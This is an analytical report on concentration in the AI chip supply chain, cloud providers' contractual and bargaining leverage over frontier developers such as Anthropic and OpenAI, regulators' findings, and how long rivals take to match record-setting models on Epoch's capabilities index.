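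Regulators subtract only the capacity a supplier could withhold. If the largest memory maker had already promised 40 of its 55 units under long-term contracts at fixed prices, it would have 15 left, and its index at a demand of 70 would rise to 85/70, or 1.21. That makes sense for judging who could push up prices. But if an earthquake destroyed its factory or its government banned the sales, the contracted units would be lost too, so a removal test should count all 55. The difference matters for AI chips because many customers are now signing multi-year supply contracts, according to Jacobs in *Broadcom sounds the alarm*.

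Economists disagree about how well the residual supply index predicts prices. Sheffrin found that it correlated significantly with the gap between price and cost in California. *What Does the Evidence Really Say About the Residual Supply Index* (Arnedillo, 2011) argues that errors in analysis and modelling may explain a similar correlation in a later study. *Predicting market power in wholesale electricity markets* (Newbery, 2008) finds the index most useful for markets with one dominant supplier or several similar ones. For frontier AI, the outcome of interest is usually the number of chips produced, so the index's simple arithmetic matters more than how well it predicts prices.

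Two other weaknesses do carry over. When demand exceeds total capacity, as it did in California's peak hour of 2000, every supplier is pivotal under the index, however small. The analyst then needs to look at each one's share of output. The index also treats all capacity as interchangeable. Sheffrin notes that it ignores congestion within the grid, which can stop spare power from reaching where it is needed. Similarly, a memory maker's spare capacity doesn't help a chip designer whose chips need a type of memory that the maker can't yet produce.

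### Applying the test to each layer

The table gives the index for the largest supplier in each of five layers, assuming that buyers need everything the layer produces. This assumption was nearly true for most of the layers in 2026. The replacement times are rough judgements, based on the evidence below, of how long it would take to restore today's output.

| Layer | Largest supplier | Share | Index | Rough replacement time |
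|---|---|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography machines | ASML | 100% | 0 | Perhaps a decade |
| Leading-edge wafers | TSMC | about 90% | 0.10 | Five years or more |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC | about 90% | 0.10 | Three years or more |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix | 50% | 0.50 | Two years or more |
| AI chip design | Nvidia | about two-thirds | 0.33 | One to two years |

All of these suppliers can refuse to supply a direct customer, but those further up the chain have less control over which developers they affect. TSMC could refuse to make Google's TPUs. ASML could refuse to sell TSMC a machine, but TSMC would have used that machine to make chips for many designers, whose chips go to many developers.

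**Lithography.** *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* calls ASML a particularly clear chokepoint. ASML itself depends on Carl Zeiss as the sole supplier of its mirrors and Trumpf as the sole supplier of the lasers that drive its light source, so their indices for these parts are also zero. There is little firm evidence about how long a rival would need to replace any of the three companies, but a decade seems more plausible than a year or two.

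ASML's withdrawal would still have little effect on chip output at first. Chipmakers would keep using the machines they own for as long as they could get parts and maintenance. The loss would grow as new factories went without machines. ASML may therefore be close to irrelevant to next month's chip output, yet pivotal for most of the growth planned over the next several years. (Who would actually decide that ASML should stop is another matter.)

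Other inputs to chip factories have more suppliers. Akimitsu reports that five firms make 90 percent of silicon wafers, the blank discs on which chipmakers print circuits. No wafer maker dominates its market as ASML does, but if only 5 percent of the wafer industry's capacity were idle, any maker with more than 5 percent of total capacity would be pivotal until the others expanded.

**Leading-edge wafers.** TSMC's index of 0.10 counts demand from all customers, including phone makers. AI accounted for little of that demand in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used over 90 percent of the world's supply of HBM and of TSMC-style packaging that year, but only about 12 percent of leading-edge wafers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives slightly lower figures (90 percent for HBM, 87 percent for packaging and 10 percent for wafers), probably in part because it assumes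 different delays between making a component and selling the finished chip.

TSMC's rivals make about a tenth of the world's leading-edge wafers, nearly enough in theory to have supplied all four designers in 2025. If only AI demand counted, at 11 percent of the total, TSMC's index would be 10/11, or about 0.9. But the rivals had other customers, and the designers would have had to rework their chips for a different factory's process.

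By 2026 this no longer worked even in theory. Many AI chips moved to TSMC's 3-nanometre process (N3) that year. The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines* cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that AI accounts for just under 60 percent of N3 output in 2026 and will reach 86 percent in 2027. If rivals also have a tenth of this newer capacity, TSMC's index for AI demand alone falls to about 0.2.

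SemiAnalysis expects TSMC to need at least two years to meet demand in full. To replace TSMC, rivals would have to expand about tenfold, which would presumably take much longer. TSMC already decides who gets scarce wafers. *TSMC struggles to meet surging AI chip demand amid data center boom* (Maruccia) reports that it turned down requests from Nvidia and Broadcom for more chips. *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reported in September 2026 that Nvidia and Apple still had most of TSMC's advanced capacity, while Amazon's chip unit had gained a larger allocation of 3-nanometre wafers.

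**Advanced packaging.** TSMC's share of packaging is about the same as its share of wafers, but packaging lines are quicker to add. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC's packaging capacity grew from 35,000–40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 to 65,000–75,000 at the end of 2025. If rivals started with a tenth of the world's capacity and also doubled it every year, they would need a little over three years to reach today's world total. They would probably take longer, because *How to Catch a GPU* finds no current alternative to TSMC with comparable scale or yield (the proportion of packages that work).

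Other foundries and packaging firms are already taking orders that TSMC can't fill, as Chen reported in July in *TSMC's AI bottleneck spills demand across the semiconductor supply chain* (2026). DonanımHaber's *TSMC talebe yetişemiyor* names ASE, SPIL, Powertech and KYEC among the Taiwanese firms picking up orders, and reports that Intel is expanding its own packaging technology, EMIB. GlobalFoundries will make silicon interposers, the thin wiring layers between processor and memory, for TSMC, but it doesn't expect to increase production until 2028.

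Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in large quantities. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) puts their shares at 50, 33 and 18 percent in the second quarter of 2026. If these shares roughly match capacity and buyers need all of that capacity, the three have indices of about 0.50, 0.67 and 0.82. Even Micron is then pivotal, and would remain so unless demand fell by nearly a fifth.

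A threshold of 90 percent market share would exclude SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, but it might not exclude their governments. The South Korean government could in principle cut off the 83 percent of supply that comes from SK Hynix and Samsung. Together with the United States, where Micron is based, it could cut off 100 percent.

The memory market has become less concentrated, but any of the three suppliers could still cause a shortage. Akimitsu reports a Herfindahl–Hirschman index of 4,174, while market shares for the second quarter of 2026 give about 3,900. A more even split helps customers little if every supplier is running at full capacity.

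If SK Hynix withdrew, the other two memory makers would have to double their output to restore the total. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) projects that the memory shortage will continue through 2027 even with all three firms producing, so an estimate of less than two years to replace SK Hynix's output looks optimistic. Major customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines and the EUV machines they need. ASML makes those machines, so an interruption there would slow growth in the production of memory as well as processors.

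**Chip design.** Fishman treats Nvidia's share of over 85 percent of AI chips as effectively a monopoly. Epoch AI's figure of about two-thirds is more useful here because it counts Google's and Amazon's own chips, the most obvious replacements for Nvidia's.

Nvidia doesn't own the factories that make its chips. In 2025 it used 58.5 percent of TSMC-style packaging and 69.3 percent of high-bandwidth memory, according to Epoch AI. If Nvidia stopped selling chips and gave up its orders, other designers could take over that capacity. Epoch assumes packaging takes place about eight weeks before a chip is sold, so output of existing designs such as TPUs could start to rise within a few quarters. TSMC would first have to adapt some lines, since Nvidia's newer chips use a different version of TSMC's CoWoS packaging from Google's and Amazon's. Customers would also have to rewrite software.

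Nvidia would probably take less time to replace than SK Hynix, even though it has a larger share of its market. In the first few months, Nvidia's withdrawal could still do more damage than almost any other firm's. If Nvidia kept its orders for packaging and memory while refusing to sell the finished chips, its rivals would have to wait for new factories to be built.

Nvidia can also hold rivals back as a buyer, by reserving high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that Google and AMD then can't use. Its spending on HBM rose from about $8.4 billion in 2024 to $24.3 billion in 2025, while the whole market only roughly doubled. An analyst who tests only what would happen if Nvidia stopped selling would miss this power.

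### How the bottleneck moved

An AI chip needs a processor, memory and packaging, so the scarcest of the three limits output. If each is measured by the number of chips it is enough for,

chips made = min(wafers, packaging, memory)

The bottleneck affects which suppliers are pivotal. Suppose an industry has enough wafers for 20 million chips a year, packaging for 6 million and memory for 5 million. Memory limits output to 5 million chips. A small firm that can package 0.6 million could close without reducing output, because the other firms can package 5.4 million. Its index is 5.4/5, or 1.08.

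Now suppose the memory makers expand to 7 million. Packaging becomes the bottleneck, and output rises to 6 million. The small firm's index falls to 5.4/6, or 0.9, so it is now pivotal even though it has not changed. A packaging firm that handles the other 5.4 million is pivotal in both cases.

The bottleneck moved from packaging to memory during 2025. The table shows how much of each component the four large US chip designers used, according to Epoch AI.

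| Quarter | Share of packaging | Share of HBM |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 (Q4) | 98% | 64% |
| Early 2025 (Q1) | 99% | 85% |
| Late 2025 (Q4) | 84% | 97% |

TSMC eased the packaging shortage by roughly doubling its capacity. Meanwhile, chip designers needed far more memory because they made more chips and each chip used more. Nvidia's H100 has 80 gigabytes of HBM, and its B300 has 288.

These shares can understate how scarce a component was, because other buyers may have taken the capacity the four didn't use. The four used only 64 percent of HBM in late 2024, but Epoch AI attributes much of the rest to Chinese companies that were stockpiling before US export controls took effect. Samsung alone may have shipped those companies $1.3 billion to $1.7 billion of memory in December, in a quarter when the whole market was worth $7.5 billion. Epoch AI trusts its annual figures more than its quarterly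 ones, which depend heavily on assumptions about timing.

Wafers constrained AI chip production less than packaging or HBM did during this period. More packaging or HBM required new production lines, whereas an AI chip designer could get more wafers by outbidding phone and computer makers. Designers can still do this to some extent. The Decoder reports a SemiAnalysis calculation that a quarter of the N3 wafers now going to smartphones would be enough for about 700,000 more of Nvidia's Rubin chips. As AI's share of wafers rises, however, designers increasingly have to outbid one another.

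Spending does not track these changes well. Epoch AI estimates that HBM rose from 52 percent of the four designers' spending on components in early 2024 to 63 percent in late 2025, while packaging fell from 19 to 15 percent. Packaging was nevertheless the tighter constraint in the middle of that period, when it accounted for less than a fifth of spending, far less than HBM.

Spending can mislead partly because it rises whenever chips use more of a component, whether or not the component is scarce. It also doesn't show who could replace the supplier. Glass cloth is especially easy to overlook because Epoch's breakdown groups it with other minor parts that together make up about a tenth of costs.

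### The position in late 2026

By the third quarter of 2026, no single component stood out as the bottleneck. TSMC's 3-nanometre wafers, 2-nanometre wafers and packaging were all in short supply, according to Chen's September report. SemiAnalysis expected demand for 3-nanometre wafers to exceed TSMC's normal capacity in the second half of the year. Memory output was growing, but TrendForce's *HBM Industry Analysis* (2026) forecast that average prices for high-bandwidth memory (HBM) would rise sharply in 2027 as customers switch to the next generation, HBM4.

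The packaging constraint may ease again. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* cites industry estimates that TSMC can package over 106,000 wafers a month in 2026 and aims for 227,000 in 2027. That would double capacity again, but the machines it needs now take up to eight months to arrive. Testing could also slow output. Nvidia's Blackwell chips reportedly take three to four times as long to test as the previous generation, and Rubin chips could take up to seven times as long. According to Jacobs, a Broadcom manager told reporters that lasers and circuit boards are scarce too.

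When several components are this scarce, expanding production of one may add few chips before another runs short. The shortages also make many firms pivotal at once, at least for a few months. Most would lose that position if their layer gained some spare capacity, but ASML and TSMC would keep it because their competitors are too small or don't exist.

Electric power could limit AI even if chips were plentiful. Epoch AI's component figures leave out power and other data-centre equipment, so they don't settle whether this is happening. The shortages suggest that power is not yet the main limit across the whole industry, though it may be at individual data centres. Companies that couldn't switch on the chips they already had would have little reason to pay for a memory maker's new factory or compete for TSMC's wafers. But companies order chips long before installing them, so they may be counting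 on power that will arrive late. A growing stock of delivered but unused chips would be stronger evidence that power had become the main limit.

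## What cloud providers can do to developers

The renter of an AI chip controls what runs on it during the lease, and the owner controls what happens to it afterward. Depending on the contract, someone may also have the right to take the chip away from the renter early.

SpaceX owns the Nvidia chips that Anthropic rents near Memphis, and from early 2027 either company can give 90 days' notice to end the arrangement. Anthropic also leases Google's TPUs through Broadcom, but neither side can cancel those leases unless the other defaults. In one such deal, worth $63 billion, banks and the investment firm Blackstone will finance a new company to buy the equipment, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*. That company will own many chips but have almost no power over Anthropic as long as Anthropic pays the rent.

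A developer that pays for chips may not control their use. Epoch AI notes that a developer may be unable to switch the chips that cloud companies use to serve its models over to research.

Google DeepMind and Meta's AI lab use chips that their parent companies own. Google could take chips away from DeepMind without breaking a contract or giving notice, so in a narrow sense DeepMind has less protection than Anthropic. But that would damage Google's own frontier models, and for most questions it makes sense to count the parent and the lab as one actor.

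### Who rents from whom

OpenAI's main cloud providers in 2026 are Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. In October 2025 OpenAI committed to buying $250 billion of Azure services from Microsoft, and the next month it agreed to spend $38 billion with Amazon over seven years. The Wall Street Journal reported a contract with Oracle worth about $300 billion over roughly five years, and CoreWeave valued its contracts with OpenAI at up to $22.4 billion. These figures date from 2025, and later amendments may have changed them.

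OpenAI's past payments were much more concentrated than that list suggests. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, cites leaked accounts showing that about 81 percent of OpenAI's cost of revenue in 2025 went to Microsoft. This probably overstates how much of OpenAI's computing Microsoft provided, because OpenAI also paid Microsoft a share of its sales.

Anthropic's contracts are better documented because it published a prospectus in October 2026, before selling shares to the public. The table shows the five largest contracts with stated amounts, as listed in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Each yearly figure is the contract's total divided by its length in years, except SpaceX's, which is the full monthly rate times twelve.

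| Provider | Amount | Term | Per year | Early exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom (TPU leases) | about $161 billion | Five years per lease | $32 billion | Only on default |
| SpaceX | up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | $37 billion | Either side, on 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
| Google | at least $114.5 billion | To July 2033 | $16 billion | Anthropic, if Google breaches |
| Amazon | at least $110 billion | To April 2036 | $11 billion | Anthropic, if Amazon breaches |
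| Microsoft | at least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to May 2033 | $7 billion | Anthropic, if Microsoft breaches or fails to deliver |

Anthropic has also agreed to spend up to $44.6 billion with Nscale and about $41.3 billion with Lambda, two smaller cloud companies. In November it raised its commitment to Google to about $121 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*.

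The totals understate SpaceX's importance relative to Google and Amazon because its contract is much shorter. Anthropic will pay SpaceX more than twice as much per year as it pays Google and more than three times as much as it pays Amazon. SpaceX accounts for 36 percent of the yearly spending in the table and is the provider that can leave soonest.

Counting suppliers can also exaggerate how independent a developer is. Broadcom and Google together account for nearly half of the yearly spending, but both supply chips that Google designs. Anthropic has rented space for more chips in Kentucky from Terawulf, a data-centre company, and Mint's *Anthropic IPO* reports that Google has guaranteed that $19 billion lease too.

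SpaceX supplies its own developer, SpaceXAI, and also rents computing capacity to Google, according to Epoch AI. Google competes with both SpaceXAI and Anthropic, and it supplies capacity to Anthropic.

### What OpenAI renegotiated with Microsoft

A cloud provider can hold power over a developer by restricting its dealings with other providers. Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019 and became its exclusive cloud provider in 2023. The companies dropped that exclusivity in January 2025 but kept other restrictions, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise the terms of their AI partnership* (2026). Microsoft still had the exclusive right to sell OpenAI's models through its cloud, which limited what OpenAI could offer Amazon or Google.

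That right ended in April 2026. Under the new terms, which Microsoft (2026) published in *The next phase of the Microsoft-OpenAI partnership*, OpenAI can sell all its products through any cloud. Microsoft remains its "primary cloud partner", and new products go to Azure first unless Microsoft cannot support them and chooses not to. Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of its revenue from OpenAI's models, but OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a revenue share through 2030, at the same percentage but with a cap on the total.

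Microsoft also kept a licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, though it is no longer exclusive. The licence is easy to overlook in a removal test. If the two companies fell out, OpenAI would have to find other data centres, while Microsoft would presumably still have models to sell.

Microsoft and OpenAI's renegotiation made it easier for OpenAI to leave Microsoft but did not add any data centres it could move to. Foley (2026), in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*, points out that OpenAI already had deals with Amazon and Google. The change probably mattered more for where OpenAI could sell its models than for where it could train them.

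### Share, notice and replacement time

A simple test of a provider's power combines the share of a developer's compute that it supplies with the time the developer would need to replace that share. Notice shortens the gap, because the developer can start looking before the chips go. If the replacement capacity arrives all at once,

months lost = share × (replacement time − notice)

The result is in months of the developer's total compute, and it is zero if the notice is longer than the replacement time. If a provider supplies half of a developer's compute, gives three months' notice and takes four months to replace, the developer loses half a month of compute. The loss is 3.6 months if the provider supplies only a fifth but leaves without notice and takes 18 months to replace.

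Anthropic usually books capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, which is a reasonable first guess at how long it would take to replace a provider's capacity. If SpaceX's share of Anthropic's compute matched its 36 percent share of the spending in the table, and SpaceX left on 90 days' notice, Anthropic would lose the equivalent of 3.2 to 5.4 months of its total compute, assuming the replacements arrived all at once. If they instead arrived steadily from the day of the notice, the loss would be 1.2 to 2.3 months.

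Spending is an imperfect guide to compute, however. Anthropic said in its prospectus that short-term capacity usually costs more per unit, so SpaceX's share of Anthropic's chips may be below 36 percent. The spending on Amazon is a contractual minimum, and Anthropic could well be using more. But much of Broadcom's equipment will not arrive until 2027 or later, which makes SpaceX more important in the meantime.

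Anthropic could also find replacements faster than its usual booking time suggests. When demand outran its capacity in 2026, it bought $5 billion of short-term compute. But most of that compute may have come from SpaceX. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) calculate in *Anthropic and SpaceX* that an unnamed customer paid SpaceX about $5.03 billion in the third quarter, and Bloomberg has identified that customer as Anthropic. If the two sums largely overlap, we can learn little from the purchase about where Anthropic would get compute if SpaceX left.

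The SpaceX deal shows how quickly a developer can sometimes add capacity. Anthropic agreed to rent the Colossus 1 data centre in May 2026, and the capacity came online that month and the next. The site was available because SpaceX had struggled to use it. Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, reports that SpaceX had communication delays between Colossus 1 and its other data centres, and problems with mismatched chips. An analyst shouldn't assume that another rival will have a spare site of this size when the next provider leaves.

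Amazon scored high on this test at the end of 2025, when its Trainium2 chips made up about half of Anthropic's capacity. Losing 52 percent of its compute without notice for 12 to 18 months would have delayed Anthropic by 6.2 to 9.4 months. Amazon was unlikely to cut off this compute by choice, but a court order or a government ban might have had the same effect.

### Bargaining by outside options

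A provider usually uses its power to get better terms from a developer, without cutting off the developer's access to chips. The terms each side can demand depend on its outside option, which is what it would get if they failed to agree.

Suppose some rented capacity is worth $100 million a month to a developer. If the deal fell through, the provider could rent the chips to somebody else for $50 million. The developer's best alternative, after paying for it, would be worth $20 million. A deal therefore makes the two companies together $30 million better off (100 − 50 − 20). In the standard solution, which John Nash proposed in 1950, two equally strong bargainers split this gain equally. The provider gets its $50 million plus half the gain, so the rent is $65 million and the developer keeps $35 million.

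If V is what the capacity is worth to the developer, r what the provider could get elsewhere and d what the developer could get elsewhere, then

rent = ½ (V + r − d)

The next table keeps V at $100 million and changes the outside options.

| Situation | Provider's option (r) | Developer's option (d) | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 50 | 20 | 65 |
| Spare capacity runs out everywhere | 70 | 0 | 85 |
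| Developer's software also runs on a rival's chips | 50 | 40 | 55 |
| Few other customers can use the provider's chips | 30 | 20 | 55 |
| Provider badly wants the chips for its own models | 90 | 20 | No deal |

When compute is scarce, a cloud provider has more leverage over a developer because it can easily find another customer, while the developer would struggle to find another provider. Anthropic said in its prospectus that it has consistently had too little compute to meet customer demand. RTTNews' *Anthropic Faces Cloud Capacity Challenges As AI Spending Soars* (2026) reports that Anthropic has struggled to get enough compute from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which increasingly see it as a competitor.

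In the last row, the two companies would get more in total separately (90 + 20) than together, so the provider takes its chips back. CNA's *Musk says SpaceX did not commit to long-term Colossus lease with Anthropic* reports that Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, promised Anthropic a reasonable way out but said that if compute became very tight, "we might need it back at some point". The technical problems at Colossus 1 made SpaceX less likely to take it back in the short run, since the site was worth less to SpaceX than to a tenant.

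SpaceX also told the US Securities and Exchange Commission in June that if Anthropic left, it could easily rent the capacity to other customers or use it for its own models. SpaceX had an interest in saying so, because it was explaining why it did not have to file the contracts publicly, and it would have had to file them if its business depended substantially on Anthropic. By the third quarter, Anthropic brought in 34.5 percent of SpaceX's revenue. Even with other customers waiting, replacing that much revenue at the same price could take a while.

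Software that works on only one kind of chip weakens the developer's outside option, but a specialised chip can also weaken the provider's. Andrew Giudici of the credit-rating agency KBRA told Fortune that TPUs are riskier to re-lease than Nvidia's chips because fewer customers can use them. A TPU owner that lost Anthropic might therefore have to accept a much lower rent. Anthropic has improved its position with software that spreads its work across Amazon's, Google's, Nvidia's and AMD's chips, as UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* describes.

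How much this helps depends on which theory of bargaining is right. Ken Binmore and other economists have argued that an outside option matters only if it beats what its holder would get by continuing to negotiate. If so, two equally patient companies would split the $100 million evenly. The rent would be $50 million in the starting case and $70 million when capacity ran out. Running on a rival's chips would not lower the rent, because the developer's $40 million alternative would be worse than the $50 million it was getting. Running on those chips would still protect the developer if the provider left.

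When a cloud provider raises its prices, it mostly moves money from the developer to itself. The increase affects frontier AI development if the developer then buys less compute, but a developer with plenty of cash may pay more and buy the same amount.

### Contracts, shares and sales

Long contracts limit a provider's power if they oblige it to keep supplying. The exit terms reported for Amazon, Google and Microsoft concern Anthropic's right to leave, not the providers' obligation to supply. Anthropic has to pay them a minimum whether or not it uses the chips. It also warned investors that its suppliers might curtail its compute, raise the price or end the contracts, according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*. A developer bound by a contract that its provider can end would be worse off than one with no contract.

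The later years of these contracts may not take effect as written. Corey Quinn, an economist who advises companies on cloud spending, told CNBC that Anthropic's ten-year agreement with Amazon will almost certainly be renegotiated long before it ends. If it is, each side's outside options will again affect the terms.

Cloud companies also own large stakes in the developers they supply, so cutting one off would cost them money. Google expects to own about 13 percent of Anthropic after the share sale. Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) reports that Anthropic was seeking a valuation of about $2 trillion. At that valuation, a cutoff that reduced Anthropic's value by a tenth would cost Google about $26 billion. Other shareholders would bear the remaining 87 percent of the loss, and the stake would not deter Google if its own AI business stood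 to gain more than $26 billion from the cutoff.

Amazon has invested about $18 billion in Anthropic and may invest up to $15 billion more, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*. It owns roughly 9 percent of the company, and its stake is capped at 12 percent. Anthropic's business partners generally hold non-voting shares, so their influence has to come from something other than shareholder votes.

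Cloud providers can influence developers through money they have promised but not yet paid. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that Google can make $30 billion of its funding depend on revenue targets. Broadcom has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of lease payments as notes, which are loans that can turn into shares. The notes carry 9 percent interest, which rises to 13 percent if Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions. Terms like these give a supplier more power over a developer when the developer's business weakens.

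Anthropic could probably cope for a time without one such source. It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and unused credit at the end of September 2026, and about $70 billion of its commitments fall due within a year.

Cloud providers also sell Anthropic's models. These sales brought in 48 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11 percent in 2023. A provider could therefore hurt Anthropic by no longer selling its models, even if it kept supplying chips. Some customers would buy from Anthropic directly, but others would choose another model from the cloud provider that already handles their data and billing. The provider would lose its fee, which Reuters calculated at about 16 cents per dollar of such sales in 2025.

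Removing a single cloud company could thus deprive a developer of computing, funding and sales at once. An analyst who counts only chips would miss the lost funding and sales. The losses also reinforce one another, because a developer with less revenue can spend less on replacement capacity.

### What competition authorities found

*Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*, a January 2025 staff report from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), examined Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic, using documents the agency had ordered the companies to provide. The cloud companies had received significant equity and rights to a share of revenue, and some also had consultation or exclusivity rights. The developers had to spend a large part of the investment on their partner's cloud services, so some of the money went back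 to the investor.

The FTC staff identified three possible harms from the partnerships: they could make computing and engineering talent harder for other AI developers to get, make it harder to switch providers, and give the cloud companies sensitive technical and business information that their rivals lacked. The staff did not conclude that anyone had broken the law. They also did not estimate how long a switch would take, which is the most important information for a removal test.

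In the UK, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) reviewed the same three partnerships as possible mergers and decided that none qualified for a full investigation. In March 2025, it decided that Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI did not qualify because it thought Microsoft had gained material influence over OpenAI in 2019 but had not since moved to outright control. Merger law sets a high threshold here, and a cloud company could be pivotal for a developer's next training run with much less control than the law requires.

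A separate CMA inquiry into the whole cloud market, which ended in July 2025, found that Amazon and Microsoft each had 30 to 40 percent of UK customers' spending on cloud services, and that fewer than 1 percent of customers switched provider each year. The inquiry group blamed the low switching rate on technical barriers and fees for moving data out. It also found that Microsoft's software licensing put rival clouds at a disadvantage. It recommended that the CMA consider using its newer powers over digital markets against Amazon and Microsoft, which would require further investigations.

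Those findings fit ordinary businesses better than frontier developers. A retailer may stay with one cloud because moving its databases would take its engineers a year. OpenAI and Anthropic already use several providers, negotiate their own terms, and have far more engineers who can do such work. Their main difficulty is finding enough unreserved chips, which a ban on data-transfer fees would do little to solve.

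In November 2025, the European Commission opened inquiries into whether Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services should come under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on the largest online platforms. In the United States, the most visible change since the FTC staff report has been the companies' own decision to end Microsoft's exclusive right to sell OpenAI's models. Anthropic told investors in October 2026 that its ties to cloud companies had already attracted antitrust scrutiny and could attract more.

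## How much one developer's withdrawal would delay the frontier

A cloud company that cuts off a developer can set that developer back by months but may delay the frontier much less. If a rival was about to release an equally capable model, that level of capability arrives only a few weeks late.

People who build frontier AI often say that if they stopped, someone else would do it. A removal test can estimate how long that replacement would take. The analyst takes the most capable model a developer has released, imagines that the developer had withdrawn beforehand, and estimates when another developer would have reached the same level. As a first approximation, the delay is the time by which the next developer trails.

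### From points to weeks

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks, or standard tests of what models can do, into one score per model. A plain average would be misleading, because some benchmarks are much harder than others and few models have taken them all. Epoch therefore estimates a capability C for each model and a difficulty D for each benchmark, roughly on the assumption that

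expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where a measures how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should get half marks. Epoch can then compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models link the tests. The units are arbitrary: Epoch fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150.

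Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* estimates that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards. A later estimate from Epoch AI, which starts with the first reasoning models in September 2024, is 14 a year. (Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering.) Dividing by this rate turns a gap in points into a delay:

delay = gap in points / points gained per year

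In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led with 167 points, and the next developer's best model had 165. At a rate of 14 or 15 points a year, that two-point gap equals about seven weeks of progress. At the slower rate before April 2024, it would have equaled 13 weeks.

A two-point gap is well within the index's margin of error. Epoch's 90 percent interval for GPT-5.5 Pro, for example, runs from 159 to 165, or about five months of progress. In November, Epoch changed its statistical method so that it could directly estimate the probability that one model is better than another (Barry 2026, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*). *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026) puts the probability that Astra is more capable than Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 72 percent. That leaves a 28 percent chance that Anthropic had already caught up when it released Opus 5.5 in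 late September. If it had, removing OpenAI at that point would not have delayed the frontier.

The choice of index matters too. Epoch's new method gives a 99 percent probability that Astra is more capable than Claude Fable 5.1, but Artificial Analysis (2026), which runs a rival index, had the two models tied in September. Tim H (2026) describes another problem in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*. In the formula above, no finite capability gives a perfect score, so the analyst has to choose a value below 100 percent to stand in for one. As models max out more benchmarks, that value probably matters most for the leaders.

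### How long rivals took to catch up

Past releases offer a check on the September estimate of seven weeks. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead on Epoch's index has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, when Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4. The median leading model held the lead for about seven weeks. The match is partly luck, because this count tracks changes between models, while a removal test measures the effect of losing a developer. In 8 of the 17 changes up to June 2026, a developer overtook its own earlier model. OpenAI led for 668 (80 percent) of the 831 days between Claude 3 Opus and Claude Fable 5.

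For each of ten record-setting models, the table leaves out the model's developer and uses Epoch's list of scores and release dates to show when the others reached the same score. The last two rows also use the newer scores from Bogaart and colleagues and a report by the blogger Zvi, in *AI #195*, that GPT-6.2 Astra matched Claude Fable 5.2 on the index.

| Record-setting model | Developer | First model from a rival to match it | Days |
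|---|---|---|---|
| o1 (December 2024) | OpenAI | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 104 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (March 2025) | Google DeepMind | o3 | 16 |
| o3 (April 2025) | OpenAI | Gemini 3 Pro | 216 |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | OpenAI | Gemini 3 Pro | 103 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | Google DeepMind | GPT-5.2 | 23 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro (December 2025) | OpenAI | Claude Opus 4.7 | 126 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro (April 2026) | OpenAI | Claude Fable 5 | 47 |
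| Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | Anthropic | GPT-6 Astra | 86 |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | OpenAI | Claude Fable 5.2 | 67 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) | Anthropic | GPT-6.2 Astra | 8 |

OpenAI set ten records between September 2024 and April 2026, including some that the table omits. Rivals took a median of 108 days to match them, about twice the seven weeks estimated from the count of models. Removing Google would have delayed the frontier by about two or three weeks on each of two occasions. Anthropic set no record between September 2024 and June 2026, so by this measure removing it would not have delayed the frontier at any point in those nearly 21 months.

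These delays are sensitive to small differences in score. Grok 4 came out 84 days after o3 and scored within 0.2 points of it, but the table doesn't count it as catching up because its score was slightly lower. In the scores Epoch AI uses to compare open-weight and closed models, Grok 4 is slightly ahead of o3, and Claude Opus 4.6 is ahead of GPT-5.2 Pro. Using those scores shortens the delay for o3 from 216 days to 84, and the delay for GPT-5.2 Pro from 126 days to 56.

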